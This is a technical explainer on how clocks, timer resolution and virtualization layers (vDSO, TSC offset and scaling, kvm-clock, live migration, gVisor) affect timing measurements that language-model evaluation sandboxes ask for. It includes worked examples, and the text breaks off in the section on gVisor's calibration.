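# Clocks, timer resolution and virtualization effects in evaluation sandboxes

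## Clocks, and the timing questions an evaluation can ask

Many evaluations of language models give the model a sandbox, an isolated environment in which it can run the code it writes. Some questions in these evaluations require a measurement rather than knowledge, and many of these concern time, such as how long a program runs, which of two programs is faster, or what today's date is. The sandbox determines which clocks a program can read, how finely those clocks tick and how much processor time the program gets, so a model can measure carefully and still report a number that differs from the one its grader obtained elsewhere.

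An evaluation might give a model a Python file that sorts a million numbers and ask how long the sort takes on the current machine. From training data about sorting, the model can predict that the work grows roughly as n log n and guess that the sort takes between a few milliseconds and about a second. The actual time depends on the processor, the memory, the Python version, the order of the input (Python sorts a list much faster if it is already in order) and whatever else the machine is running. Training data cannot contain these details for a machine that the model first encounters during the evaluation.

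The spread can be large even for the same code on the same chip. *PEP 418* (Simpson, Jewett and colleagues, 2012), the design document for most of Python's present timing functions, reports how long it took to read Linux's monotonic clock on a desktop processor. The read took 27 nanoseconds when the kernel used the processor's time-stamp counter (TSC) as its clock source, and 723 nanoseconds when it used an older timer, the ACPI power-management timer. The clock source is a kernel setting that does not appear in the program's code.

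### Elapsed time, CPU time and calendar time

"How long" is ambiguous. Elapsed time is the time between two events in the outside world, whether or not the program was running. CPU time is the time a processor spent executing the program, as the operating system counts it. Calendar time is the date and time of day on a system clock.

A script that waits 0.2 seconds for a disk, sorts for 0.4 seconds and then sleeps for one second has an elapsed time of 1.6 seconds and a CPU time of a little over 0.4 seconds. If four threads keep four processors busy in parallel for 0.4 seconds, the elapsed time is 0.4 seconds and the CPU time is 1.6 seconds. CPU time can therefore be shorter or longer than elapsed time, and a question that refers only to "the running time" has two defensible answers.

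Subtracting one calendar reading from another gives the elapsed time only if nothing corrected the clock in between. Most computers correct their clocks continually through the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which compares the local clock with time servers. According to Simpson and colleagues, NTP by default removes an error below 128 milliseconds by running the clock fast or slow by at most half a millisecond per second, and removes a larger error in one jump. The gradual correction changes a measured duration by at most 0.05%. A 200-millisecond jump during a 400-millisecond sort makes the measured time 600 or 200 milliseconds, depending on the direction of the jump.

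### What an evaluation can ask

When a question asks for an absolute duration ("the sort takes 0.41 seconds"), every source of timing error affects the answer. A clock that runs 10% fast adds 10%, and other workloads on the same hardware add an unknown amount. The grader can only compare the answer with its own reference measurement and accept anything within some tolerance.

Errors of scale cancel in a ratio ("the built-in sort is twelve times as fast as the hand-written one"). If the clock shows 1.1 seconds for every real second, both measured durations grow by a tenth and their ratio is unchanged. Fixed overhead does distort the ratio. If two functions take 100 and 200 nanoseconds, and reading the clock adds 50 nanoseconds to each measurement, the measured ratio is 250/150, or about 1.67, instead of 2. An ordering ("which is faster?") stays correct under any distortion smaller than the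 gap between the two programs, but it is weaker for grading because a blind guess is right half the time.

A question about growth asks how the duration changes with the size of the input. The usual method is to time the program at sizes n and 2n and compute

k = log₂( T(2n) / T(n) ),

where k is close to 1 for a linear program and close to 2 for a quadratic one. For an n log n sort that goes from one to two million elements, the ratio is 2 × 20.93/19.93, or 2.10, and k is 1.07. An error of 10% in the ratio moves k by 0.14. Timing thus separates n log n from n² with ease, and it can hardly separate n log n from n. Growth is also the timing question that a model can most often answer by reading the code, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model measured anything.

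An evaluation may ask for CPU time, which excludes time spent waiting, or for a cycle count, which is the number of processor clock cycles a piece of code used. The TSC is the wrong tool for counting cycles on recent chips because it usually ticks at a constant rate even when the processor changes its frequency. A 3 GHz counter always advances by three million ticks in a millisecond, whether the core completed two million cycles or four million in that time. The processor's performance-monitoring counters provide true cycle counts, but a sandbox may not expose them.

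The remaining kind of timing question is about a date. Only the calendar clock can provide one, and if that clock is wrong, reading it again does not help because the second reading is wrong by the same amount. Without a network connection, a program inside the sandbox may have nothing to check the date against.

### How a program reads a clock on Linux

When a Python program on an ordinary Linux machine calls `time.monotonic_ns()`, the following happens.

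1. The interpreter calls `clock_gettime` in the C library and passes it the identifier of the clock it wants.
2. The C library jumps to a function in the vDSO, a piece of code that the kernel maps into the memory of every process. The program does not switch into the kernel at this point, and that saves most of the cost of a system call.
3. The vDSO function reads a page of data that the kernel keeps up to date. The page holds the time t₀ of the latest update, the counter value c₀ at that moment, and a factor m that converts counter ticks into nanoseconds.
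4. The function reads the counter itself. On x86 processors this is usually the TSC, which a program can read with a single instruction.
5. It computes t = t₀ + (c − c₀) × m. On a 3 GHz counter m is a third of a nanosecond, so 3,000,000 ticks since the last update add one millisecond.
6. It checks a sequence number to see whether the kernel rewrote the page in the meantime. If so, it starts again from step 3. Otherwise it returns the result as seconds and nanoseconds.

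The kernel applies NTP's gradual corrections by slightly increasing or decreasing the factor m, so every later reading reflects the change without extra computation.

The clock source and the clock identifier can each push a read off this fast route. A process generally cannot read an external timer without the kernel's help, and fetching a value from a device outside the core is itself slow. The file `/sys/devices/system/clocksource/clocksource0/current_clocksource` names the source in use, which in a virtual machine may be a counter that the hypervisor supplies. The blog post *On Linux vDSO and clock_gettime sometimes being slow* shows the effect of the identifier. It describes how a developer of dnsdist, a PowerDNS program, traced it under heavy load and found millions of system calls to `clock_gettime`. The vDSO function was in place, but on the kernels of the time, 3.13 to 4.11-rc3,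 it handled only the realtime and monotonic clocks and their coarse variants, and passed every other identifier to the kernel. dnsdist was using the raw monotonic clock. Newer kernels let a process read the raw clock without a system call too. Reading CPU time still takes a system call, because only the kernel has the records needed to compute it. That fits the measurements of Simpson and colleagues, in which reading the process's CPU time took 127 to 129 nanoseconds whichever hardware counter the kernel used.

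### The clock identifiers, and what Python calls

The table lists the main Linux clocks, following the March 2026 edition of Arch Linux's *clock_getres(2)* manual page. The last column is based on Python's *time* documentation, except for the process CPU clock, where *PEP 418* gives the underlying identifier.

| Identifier | What it counts | What can alter it | Python function |
|---|---|---|---|
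| CLOCK_REALTIME | Seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC, ignoring leap seconds | Jumps and rate corrections | `time()` |
| CLOCK_MONOTONIC | Time since boot, excluding suspension | Rate corrections only | `monotonic()`, `perf_counter()` |
| CLOCK_MONOTONIC_RAW | The same, at the hardware's own rate | No software correction | `clock_gettime()` with the identifier |
| CLOCK_BOOTTIME | Time since boot, including suspension | Rate corrections only | `clock_gettime()` with the identifier |
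| CLOCK_REALTIME_COARSE, CLOCK_MONOTONIC_COARSE | As the clocks they are named after, in larger steps | As for those clocks | `clock_gettime()` with the identifier |
| CLOCK_PROCESS_CPUTIME_ID | CPU time of all threads in the process | No program can set it | `process_time()` |
| CLOCK_THREAD_CPUTIME_ID | CPU time of one thread | No program can set it | `thread_time()` |

`perf_counter()` or `monotonic()` is the right choice for the sort question. On Linux both read the same clock, so `perf_counter()` has no advantage in resolution there. `time()` can return a lower value than it did a moment earlier if someone has set the clock back. A monotonic clock never goes backwards, though it may return the same value twice in a row.

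Suspending a machine can make clocks that otherwise agree differ by hours. In the manual page's sample output, the monotonic clock reads 14 hours and 33 minutes and the boot-time clock reads 20 hours and 11 minutes, because the machine had been suspended for more than five and a half hours. A program that timed itself across the whole period would have reported one figure or the other, depending on which clock identifier it used.

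`process_time()` counts CPU time used by the calling process and its threads, but not by child processes. If the Python file starts an external `sort` command and waits for it, `process_time()` records almost no time, even while the command keeps a processor fully busy.

### Resolution, read cost, precision and accuracy

People use these words loosely. The Linux manual page, for example, gives "precision" as another word for resolution. Simpson and colleagues distinguish between them. Resolution is the smallest difference in the thing measured that produces a different reading. Precision is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Accuracy is how far the readings are from the true value. Latency is how long it takes to get a reading.

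A clock can have excellent resolution and precision but poor accuracy. If a clock moves in nanosecond steps but runs 1% fast, a hundred measurements of a one-second event will all come out near 1.01 seconds. Conversely, a clock with 4-millisecond steps may be accurate to a few parts per million over an hour but too coarse to time a single function call.

Programs can request a clock's resolution through `clock_getres`, but the result is a poor guide to the actual resolution. Linux reports one nanosecond for the realtime and monotonic clocks regardless of the clock source, even when the source is the ACPI timer, which ticks 3,579,545 times a second, or once every 279 nanoseconds. The reported resolution can also be too coarse. *PEP 418* lists OpenBSD 5.0 as reporting 10 milliseconds for its monotonic clock, although two readings could differ by as little as 5 microseconds. The C function `clock()`,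 which returns CPU time, had a reported resolution of one microsecond on Linux 3.0 but moved in steps of 10 milliseconds. These systems date from around 2012 and their figures are out of date, but the same mismatch can occur wherever the reported resolution describes the format of the returned time rather than the counter behind it.

The number format can also limit a clock's resolution. Python's `time()` returns seconds since 1970 as a 64-bit floating-point number, which has 53 significant binary digits. The count is now between 2³⁰ and 2³¹ seconds, so neighbouring representable values are 2⁻²² seconds, or about 238 nanoseconds, apart. In *PEP 564*, Stinner (2017) observed this spacing on a Fedora machine, where the smallest non-zero difference between consecutive `time()` reads was 239 nanoseconds, rounded up. The smallest difference was 84 nanoseconds for `time_ns()`, which returns a whole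 number of nanoseconds.

### Finding the effective resolution

The resolution that matters for a measurement is the effective one, the smallest non-zero step that a program observes. A program finds it by reading the clock in a tight loop and recording each change:

```python
import time
from statistics import median

def observed_steps(clock=time.monotonic_ns, changes=200, limit=20_000_000):
    steps, last = [], clock()
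    for _ in range(limit):
        now = clock()
        if now != last:
            steps.append(now - last)
            last = now
            if len(steps) == changes:
                break
    return (min(steps), median(steps)) if steps else None
```

On an ordinary Linux machine with a TSC, the probe typically returns between a few tens and a few hundred nanoseconds. That figure is the gap between two Python calls, and a Python program cannot observe anything finer, although the underlying counter advances about every third of a nanosecond on a 3 GHz chip. If the clock instead has a true step of 4 milliseconds and each pass takes 100 nanoseconds, about 40,000 readings in a row are identical before the value jumps by 4,000,000 nanoseconds. *PEP 418* records steps of that size for the coarse clocks on Linux 3.0, and of 1 millisecond on Linux 3.3.

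If the function returns `None`, the clock did not change during twenty million reads, which take roughly two seconds. Either the clock is frozen or its step is longer than the loop's running time. Running a longer loop can distinguish the two.

The median is included because the minimum alone can mislead. For the process CPU clock on Linux 3.3, Simpson and colleagues report a smallest observed step of 1 nanosecond, although reading that clock on the same kernel version took over 100 nanoseconds. Since a read uses CPU time, the clock should advance by about that much during each read. Most likely, the kernel's count of CPU time advances unevenly, and the minimum was an unusually small step.

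### How long a run has to be

The effective resolution sets a lower limit on what a single measurement can resolve. A clock with step r reports the last tick it passed, so each reading is up to r too early, and the difference between two readings is wrong by up to r in either direction. If the run really takes T, the relative error is at most r/T. To keep it below a target e, the run must satisfy

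T ≥ r / e.

For a clock's step to be at most 1% of a run's length, the run must last at least 400 milliseconds if the step is 4 milliseconds. The minimum is one second for a 10-millisecond step and 8.4 microseconds for the 84-nanosecond step that Stinner measured.

If the task is shorter than that, an evaluation can repeat it between two clock readings and divide the elapsed time by the number of repetitions. A sort that takes 2 milliseconds needs 200 repetitions under a 4-millisecond clock. Timing each sort separately and averaging the results takes far more repetitions. Each reading is either 0 or 4 milliseconds, with equal probability if the sort starts at a random point within a clock step, so the standard deviation is 2 milliseconds. Reducing the standard error of the mean to 1% of the true value, or 0.02 milliseconds, takes (2/0.02)² = 10,000 sorts, which run for 20 seconds instead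 of 400 milliseconds.

If the timing loop reuses the same list, the first pass sorts it and every later pass times the much easier job of sorting a sorted list. Each pass therefore has to start from a fresh copy of the unsorted list, and the copying time has to be subtracted from the total.

The time needed to read the clock sets a similar limit, because a timed interval includes about one read. Keeping the resulting error below 1% requires a run of at least 2.7 microseconds if a read takes 27 nanoseconds, or about 72 microseconds if it takes 723 nanoseconds. These limits cover only the error that comes from the clock, so a run that satisfies both can still vary for other reasons, such as another process taking the processor halfway through.

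### Why sleeps overshoot

Sleeping for a known time is a poor way to check a clock, because the sleep nearly always lasts a little too long. Linux may delay a process's wake-up by up to its timer slack, 50 microseconds by default, so that the kernel can handle several wake-ups together. Once the timer has fired, the process still has to wait for a free processor, which according to Python's documentation can lengthen the sleep by an arbitrary amount. On an idle machine, the default slack may stretch a one-millisecond sleep to 1.05 milliseconds, which is 5% too long, but adds only 0.005% to a one-second sleep.

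A more serious flaw is that the check usually can't detect a clock running at the wrong rate, because the kernel usually times the sleep by the same clock that the program reads afterwards. If that clock runs 10% slow, the one-second sleep lasts about 1.1 seconds, but the program still reads 1.00. Agreement between the requested sleep and the measured time shows only that the clock moves and that the machine is not badly overloaded.

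### Types of sandbox

All of this describes a program that runs directly on a Linux kernel with access to a hardware counter. Sandboxes vary widely in how much they change this, depending on what they put between the program and the counter.

| Type | What separates the program from the host | Where its clock readings come from | Example of the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain container | The host's own kernel, which gives the processes a separate view of files, processes and network | The host kernel's clocks, by the ordinary vDSO route | Docker |
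| gVisor | The Sentry, a process that stands in for the Linux kernel and answers the program's system calls | Clocks that the Sentry provides | gVisor |
| MicroVM | A small virtual machine with a kernel of its own | The guest kernel's clocks, driven by a counter that the hypervisor presents | Firecracker |
| Restricted runtime | A language interpreter or WebAssembly engine that offers only selected functions | Whatever clock function the runtime offers, which may be coarse, frozen or missing | Pyodide, a build of Python for WebAssembly |

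The types also combine. A plain container in a public cloud often runs inside a virtual machine, so its program reads the clocks of a guest kernel, and the container's own settings don't show that the kernel is a guest.

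## How a hypervisor presents the processor's counter to a guest

In a virtual machine, the hypervisor controls what a program gets when it reads the time-stamp counter. The guest kernel builds its clocks from that value through the usual vDSO path, so a wrong hypervisor setting affects every duration a guest program measures. The same applies to a container running on a cloud virtual machine.

### What makes the counter usable as a clock

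Each processor core has its own time-stamp counter (TSC), a 64-bit register. The TSC works as a clock only if it ticks at a constant rate, its values match across cores, and the processor reads it at the intended point in the program.

*Timekeeping Virtualization for X86-Based Architectures* (Amsden, 2010) describes some chips whose counter changed speed with the processor's frequency or stopped while a core was in a deep sleep state. Linux marks chips without these faults with the flags `constant_tsc` and `nonstop_tsc` in `/proc/cpuinfo`. A guest may lack a flag even if the chip qualifies, because the hypervisor filters the list of processor features.

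Cores on one die usually share a clock signal, but separate sockets may have separate crystals whose rates differ slightly and vary with temperature. Suppose the counter on core B lags the one on core A by 3,000 ticks, which is one microsecond at 3 GHz. If the kernel moves a program from A to B between two readings, the program measures one microsecond too little, and an interval of half a microsecond comes out negative. As a safeguard, the vDSO code by Kleen and Seibold (2006), as it stood in Linux 5.0, returns the time of the kernel's latest update if the counter is below its value at that update.

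Modern processors also execute instructions out of order, so a core may read the counter before earlier work has finished. Amsden recommends a serializing instruction such as CPUID, which makes the core complete all earlier instructions first. In a guest, however, CPUID may hand control to the hypervisor and take far longer than the counter read itself. Linux uses a faster barrier. An out-of-order read is typically off by well under a microsecond, so it matters mainly when timing single function calls with raw counter reads.

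### Offset, scaling and trapping

Intel's and AMD's virtualization hardware lets the hypervisor choose how RDTSC, the instruction that reads the counter, behaves in a guest.

In the simplest arrangement, the processor executes the guest's RDTSC directly and adds a constant offset to the result. The counter should start near zero when the guest operating system boots, so the hypervisor sets the offset to minus the host's value at boot. Because control stays in the guest, the read takes about as long as on the host.

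An offset is not enough when the guest expects a different frequency from the host's, usually because it booted on another machine. The processor then has to scale the counter as well. Amsden described the hardware for this as not yet widely available in 2010. Oxide's *Live Migration and Monotonic Time*, a design document from a server manufacturer, explains how AMD and Intel processors now do it:

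guest value = host value × ratio + offset,

where the ratio is the guest's frequency divided by the host's.

A guest that needs a 2.5 GHz counter on a 3.0 GHz host has a scaling ratio of 2.5/3.0. If the host had been running for 60 seconds when the guest booted, the host's counter stood at 180 billion. The processor adds the offset after scaling, so starting the guest's counter at zero requires an offset of −180 billion × 2.5/3.0, or −150 billion. One second later, the host's counter stands at 183 billion, which scales to 152.5 billion. After the offset is added, the guest reads 2.5 billion ticks, which its kernel correctly converts to one second.

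The hardware stores the ratio with 32 binary digits after the point on AMD and 48 on Intel. On AMD, 5/6 is stored as 3,579,139,413, a third of a unit below the exact value, so the guest's counter runs slow by about 0.09 nanoseconds per second, or 8 microseconds a day. On Intel, the counter loses about a tenth of a nanosecond a day from the same rounding.

The hypervisor can also make RDTSC trap. Each read then suspends the guest while the hypervisor computes a value in software, and the guest resumes with that value. Amsden notes that trapping is enough to virtualize the counter in any way. The round trip commonly takes a thousand processor cycles or more, compared with a few dozen for a direct read.

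A guest's timing can be seriously wrong if the host's counter runs at a different rate from the one the guest kernel is configured for, and the host neither scales the counter nor traps reads of it. For example, if the host's counter runs at 3 GHz and the guest kernel is configured for 2.5 GHz, the guest counts three billion ticks in a real second and reports 1.2 seconds, so every duration it measures is 20% too long.

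A program can also make this mistake in a guest whose clocks are correct. The processor's model name often includes the chip's nominal frequency, and the hypervisor may pass that name to the guest unchanged. If the guest's counter runs at 2.5 GHz, a C program that executes RDTSC and divides the tick count by the 3.0 GHz in the name will measure a one-second run as 0.83 seconds. Calling `clock_gettime` avoids the problem because the kernel converts ticks using the counter's actual rate.

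### The fields of kvm-clock

A guest kernel needs the frequency of its counter to convert ticks to nanoseconds. kvm-clock provides the conversion ready-made. The guest registers a memory address for each virtual processor, where the hypervisor writes a 32-byte structure and updates it from time to time. *KVM-specific MSRs* (Costa, 2010) documents the fields.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `version` | An update counter, odd while the hypervisor is writing. The guest compares it before and after reading and retries if it changed |
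| `tsc_timestamp` | The guest's TSC value at the latest update |
| `system_time` | The clock's value in nanoseconds at the same moment |
| `tsc_to_system_mul` | The multiplier that converts ticks to nanoseconds |
| `tsc_shift` | A number of binary places by which to shift the tick count before multiplying: left if positive, right if negative |
| `flags` | Bit 0 is the stability flag. Bit 1 means that the host has paused the virtual processor |

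The rest of the structure is padding. The guest computes

time = ((TSC − tsc_timestamp) × 2^tsc_shift × tsc_to_system_mul) / 2³² + system_time.

The calculation uses only whole numbers, and the division by 2³² is a shift by 32 places, so the processor avoids a slow division. The initial shift keeps the product from overflowing.

For the 2.5 GHz guest, one tick lasts 0.4 nanoseconds. With a shift of −1, the multiplier has to be 0.8 × 2³², which rounds down to 3,435,973,836. After one second the counter has advanced by 2.5 billion ticks. The shift halves this to 1.25 billion, and applying the multiplier and dividing by 2³² gives 999,999,999.77. The guest drops the fraction, leaving 999,999,999 nanoseconds, one short of a full second because of rounding.

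Costa also documents a smaller structure for calendar time. It holds the date at the guest's boot in seconds and nanoseconds, to which the guest adds `system_time` to get the current date. KVM is guaranteed to fill in the structure only when the guest requests it, so a wrong date at boot stays wrong until something inside the guest corrects it.

NTP corrections on the host do not reach the guest through kvm-clock. According to a kernel patch description (Woodhouse, 2026, *KVM*), kvm-clock now follows the host's raw monotonic clock, which NTP does not adjust. If the host's crystal runs 50 parts per million fast, a guest that does no time synchronization of its own gains 4.3 seconds a day, but a duration measured in that guest is only 0.005% too long.

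### The stability flag and the system-call fallback

The stability flag guarantees that time never goes backwards between readings on different virtual processors. KVM can normally guarantee this because it runs in master-clock mode. Woodhouse and Allister (2026) explain in *KVM* that, in this mode, kvm-clock is a fixed arithmetic function of the guest's TSC, calculated from one common reference point. If the host's TSC is unreliable, or the guest's counters have unusual settings, KVM takes the time from the host's raw monotonic clock instead and leaves the flag unset.

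The code by Kleen and Seibold shows how the flag affects a clock read in a guest that uses kvm-clock.

1. The vDSO function reads the version number in the structure of virtual processor 0. It needs no other structure, because the flag implies that all of them match.
2. If the flag is unset, the function gives up and makes a system call.
3. If the flag is set, it reads the TSC with a barrier and applies the formula.
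4. It compares the version number again and starts over if the number has changed.

After a fallback, the kernel does the calculation itself. It also stores the highest time it has returned and never returns a lower one, so the program still gets a usable monotonic clock. However, each read takes longer. On the desktop that Simpson and colleagues tested in 2012, with the TSC as the clock source, a read by system call took nearly five times as long as one through the vDSO.

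### How a guest chooses its clock source

Linux gives every clock source a rating and uses the highest-rated one that works. In recent kernels the TSC is rated 300, the HPET (a timer in the chipset) 250 and the ACPI timer 200. kvm-clock starts at 400 but drops to 299 if the guest sees a TSC that is constant, does not stop and has shown no fault. A guest on modern hardware may therefore use the TSC directly, while one whose hypervisor hides the `nonstop_tsc` flag uses kvm-clock. The file `available_clocksource`, in the same directory as `current_clocksource`, lists the alternatives.

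The kernel can also stop using the TSC while the machine is running. On many systems, a watchdog compares the TSC with another timer about twice a second. If the two drift too far apart, the kernel marks the TSC unstable, logs this and switches to the next clock source. If kvm-clock is available and its stability flag is set, reads remain fast. Otherwise, the guest may switch to an emulated HPET or ACPI timer, where each read takes a system call and usually a trap to the hypervisor.

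On the same 2012 desktop, which had no hypervisor, reading the ACPI timer took about 27 times as long as reading the TSC. In a guest, the trap makes reading the ACPI timer slower still. At the desktop speeds, a profiler that reads the clock a million times adds 0.72 seconds to a run with the ACPI timer and 0.03 seconds with the TSC, so a change of clock source between two runs can make an unchanged program look slower.

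If no hardware counter is usable, a system can keep time by counting periodic timer interrupts. Amsden explains that this works badly in a guest because a busy host may fail to deliver all the interrupts. If the timer is set to 1,000 interrupts a second and the guest receives 900, its clock falls behind by a tenth of a second every second.

Kernel developers want guests to rely more on the TSC. Christopherson's *x86* patch series of May 2026 is mainly about guests under AMD's SNP and Intel's TDX, which protect a virtual machine from its host. Such guests could end up using the untrusted hypervisor's clock even though trusted firmware gave them a secure TSC. In the discussion of the series, Thomas Gleixner (tglx, 2026) agreed with a remark that kvm-clock is "completely antiquated" on modern hardware.

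### A microVM inside a cloud virtual machine

An evaluation provider that rents a virtual machine and starts microVMs inside it has two hypervisors stacked on each other. The microVM's counter then goes through two conversions. If the cloud's hypervisor applies ratio r₁ and offset o₁, and the hypervisor in the rented machine applies r₂ and o₂, the microVM reads

host value × r₁ × r₂ + (o₁ × r₂ + o₂).

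This has the same form as a single conversion, so the cloud's hypervisor can load the combined ratio and offset into the processor, and the microVM can read its counter without a trap. Suppose the rented machine is the 2.5 GHz guest from the earlier example, and one minute after booting it starts a microVM that expects 2.0 GHz. The second ratio is 0.8, so the combined ratio is 0.833 × 0.8, or 0.667. The rented machine's counter stands at 150 billion, so the second offset is −150 billion × 0.8, or −120 billion. The first offset is also −150 billion, so the combined offset is −150 billion × 0.8 − 120 billion = −240 billion. The physical counter has reached 360 billion, so the microVM's counter reads 360 billion × 0.667 − 240 billion, which is zero, as it should be at boot.

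kvm-clock can fare worse than the counter in a nested setup. According to Woodhouse's *KVM* patch of 3 July 2026, master-clock mode requires a TSC-based clock source on the host, and for the microVM the "host" is the rented machine. If that machine uses kvm-clock as its own clock source, it does not meet the condition. The microVM's kvm-clock then lacks the stability flag, and every read through it becomes a system call. `current_clocksource` inside the microVM shows `kvm-clock` either way, but a tight loop of clock reads reveals the higher cost.

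### Moving a running guest to another host

Cloud providers sometimes move a running virtual machine to another physical host, a procedure called live migration. The new host's counter has an unrelated value and perhaps a different frequency, so the hypervisor has to calculate a new offset. Oxide gives the formula

offset = −(new host's value × ratio − guest's value at the move).

Suppose the 2.5 GHz guest has run for ten seconds and its counter reads 25 billion when it moves to a 2.0 GHz host whose counter reads 500 billion. The ratio becomes 1.25, and the offset becomes 25 billion − (1.25 × 500 billion) = −600 billion. One second later, the host's counter reads 502 billion and the guest's reads 27.5 billion, an increase of 2.5 billion ticks, which is one second at 2.5 GHz.

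The calculation assumes the move is instantaneous, but a real move takes time. In a 2021 *KVM* patch series, Upton criticizes the method of saving the counter's value and writing it back later. The host's counter keeps running in the meantime, so the result depends on when the write takes effect. Saving an offset instead avoids this dependence.

kvm-clock adds another difficulty, which Zhang (2026), in *KVM*, traces through QEMU, a program that manages KVM guests. QEMU saves the guest's TSC and its kvm-clock one after the other, and restores them one after the other. If kvm-clock is saved 30 microseconds after the counter but restored 50 microseconds after it, kvm-clock falls 20 microseconds behind the counter. With changes to both QEMU and KVM, Zhang reduced the error to about 4 nanoseconds for a guest with four virtual processors that stood still for about ten seconds.

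Zhang published the kvm-clock fields from before and after that test, with a multiplier of 3,186,238,974 and a shift of −1 both times. `tsc_timestamp` rose from 32,041,800,585 to 213,016,088,950, a difference of 180,974,288,365 ticks, which the formula converts to 67,128,256,298 nanoseconds. Adding the old `system_time` of 3,639,151 gives 67,131,895,449. The new `system_time` was 4 nanoseconds higher, at 67,131,895,453.

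Replying to Zhang, Woodhouse insisted that a move within one host should cause no error. His patch series, *Cleaning up the KVM clock mess* (Woodhouse, 2026), lists three long-standing faults. First, KVM computed the clock on the host without applying the guest's scaling, so the host's value drifted from the guest's. Second, it renewed the clock's reference point more often than necessary, and each renewal could make the guest's clock jump. Third, it provided no way to transfer the exact relation between the TSC and kvm-clock to a new host.

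Woodhouse and Allister address the missing transfer with two new commands for the program that manages the guest. The first saves the kvm-clock structure as the guest sees it. The second picks a reference moment on the new host, uses the saved structure to convert the guest's counter at that moment into a time, and shifts the new clock to match. The second command fails if the saved and current TSC frequencies differ by more than 1 kHz, which at 2.5 GHz is 0.4 microseconds per second.

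Zhang tested these commands and reported zero drift. In their June 2026 *KVM* exchange, Woodhouse replied that the drift must have been "a nanosecond or two", because two of the functions involved round down. He suggested making one of them round up, and a later message in the thread proposed keeping fractions of a nanosecond. In July, Woodhouse (2026, *KVM*) still considered a final error of one nanosecond in either direction unsolved.

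The maintainers are taking up the series in parts. Christopherson (2026), in *Cleaning up the KVM clock mess*, planned to apply the early fixes first and review the rest over a longer period. In August, another reply in *Cleaning up the KVM clock mess* (2026) announced two more patches, intended for Linux 7.3. The exact transfer was still outside the main kernel on 29 August 2026, when Woodhouse's *KVM* mail described a rebased version as in testing.

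The developers also disagree about whether a guest's clock should count the time during which the guest was paused. According to Zhang's January 2026 description of QEMU, a guest saved to a file and restored an hour later loses that hour from both its TSC and its kvm-clock. Woodhouse argues in a May 2026 *KVM* mail that there is no such thing as downtime, because time continues while the processor is unavailable to the guest. If a ten-second pause interrupts a 0.4-second sort, a clock that follows Woodhouse's principle measures 10.4 seconds, and one that omits the pause measures 0.4 seconds. This question comes up much more often with snapshots than with live migration.

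### Which of these errors matter for grading

The table applies the errors to a sort that takes 0.4 seconds.

| Source of the error | Size | Effect on the measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding in the ratio or in kvm-clock | Under 1 ns per second | About 1 ns |
| Rounding in the proposed exact transfer | 1–2 ns per move | 1–2 ns |
| Frequency mismatch of 1 kHz at 2.5 GHz | 0.4 µs per second | 0.16 µs |
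| One clock read from the ACPI timer (2012 desktop) | 0.72 µs | 0.72 µs |
| Crystal off by 50 parts per million | 50 µs per second | 20 µs, or 0.005% |
| 3.0 GHz counter converted at 2.5 GHz | 20% | 80 ms |
| Ten-second stop that the clock leaves out | 10 s | 10 s less than the elapsed time |

A grader can ignore every source of error down to the crystal, since two runs of the same sort usually differ by far more than 20 microseconds. The exception is the time it takes to read the clock, which becomes a large error if the program does so around every call of a short function. Converting the counter at the wrong rate can push an honest answer outside the tolerance band, although it doesn't change the ratio between two programs' times.

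To detect a wrong clock rate, the grader has to start a ten-second sleep in the sandbox and time it from outside, because timing it inside the guest does not reveal the error. If the guest counts 1.2 seconds for every real second, the sleep ends after 8.3 real seconds.

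## Clocks and CPU time inside gVisor

In a virtual machine, an ordinary Linux kernel still computes the clocks that a program reads. Google's gVisor replaces that kernel with its own process, the Sentry, which also supplies the vDSO code that the program uses to read the time. Elapsed time in gVisor usually agrees closely with the host's because it comes from the TSC. CPU time is much less reliable because the Sentry has to estimate it.

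### How gVisor takes the kernel's place

gVisor leaves a program's own instructions alone. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, they run directly on the processor at full speed, and so do reads and writes of memory that the program has already mapped. The Sentry steps in when the program makes a system call, or when it touches memory that a kernel would first have to provide.

gVisor calls the component that intercepts system calls a platform. gVisor's *Platform Guide* describes the two in current use. Systrap relies on seccomp, a Linux feature that filters system calls. When the sandboxed program makes a call, the host kernel sends the calling thread a signal, which hands control to gVisor. The KVM platform uses the processor's virtualization hardware instead, and the Sentry then acts as guest kernel and hypervisor at once. gVisor's *Changing Platforms* recommends KVM only for physical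 machines, because systrap is often faster inside a virtual machine. An evaluation that runs gVisor on rented cloud machines will therefore usually use systrap.

Many published figures for gVisor come from a third platform, ptrace, which intercepted system calls through Linux's debugging interface and was slow. Systrap replaced it as the default in mid-2023, and according to gVisor's *platforms.md* the project no longer supports ptrace.

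### A clock read through gVisor's vDSO

When a Python program in gVisor calls `time.monotonic_ns()`, the C library calls the vDSO as it would on Linux, but the Sentry provides the vDSO's code. The Sentry also maintains a page of parameters in the program's memory, directly before that code. For the monotonic clock, the page holds a base time in nanoseconds, the TSC value at that time, the TSC's frequency and a flag that shows whether these values are ready for use. It holds the same four fields for the realtime clock, and one sequence number for the whole page.

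In the July 2024 version of gVisor's *vdso_time.cc* (2018), which Debian 13 includes, the function copies the four values for the requested clock and reads the TSC, using the same sequence-number check as on Linux. If the ready flag is unset, it makes a system call and the Sentry supplies the time. Otherwise, it computes the time itself.

The formula is

time = base time + (cycles now − base cycles) / frequency.

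If the TSC runs at 2.5 GHz and has advanced by 5,000,000 cycles since the base reading, the function adds 5,000,000 / 2,500,000,000 seconds, or 2 milliseconds. Like Linux's vDSO code, it adds nothing if the TSC is below its base value.

The code uses integer arithmetic, so the actual result is one nanosecond short. It first divides 10⁹ × 2³² by the frequency and rounds down to 1,717,986,918. It then multiplies the cycle count by that factor and drops the last 32 binary digits, which leaves 1,999,999 nanoseconds. Linux stores a precomputed factor in its own page, but gVisor's function repeats the division at every read, which adds a few nanoseconds on a typical processor.

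The file has functions only for the realtime and monotonic clocks. The Sentry maps the other identifiers onto these two, as the December 2022 version of gVisor's *sys_time.go* shows. The two coarse clocks are the same as the clocks they are named after, without the larger steps they have on Linux. The raw monotonic clock and the boot-time clock both return the monotonic clock. A program in gVisor therefore can't use the raw clock to avoid rate corrections, and comparing the raw and monotonic clocks reveals nothing.

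### Calibration against the host

The host kernel has the TSC's frequency, but the Sentry, an ordinary process on the host, has to work it out. For each sample, the Sentry reads the TSC, gets the time from the host and reads the TSC again, so the host time corresponds to some moment between the two TSC readings.

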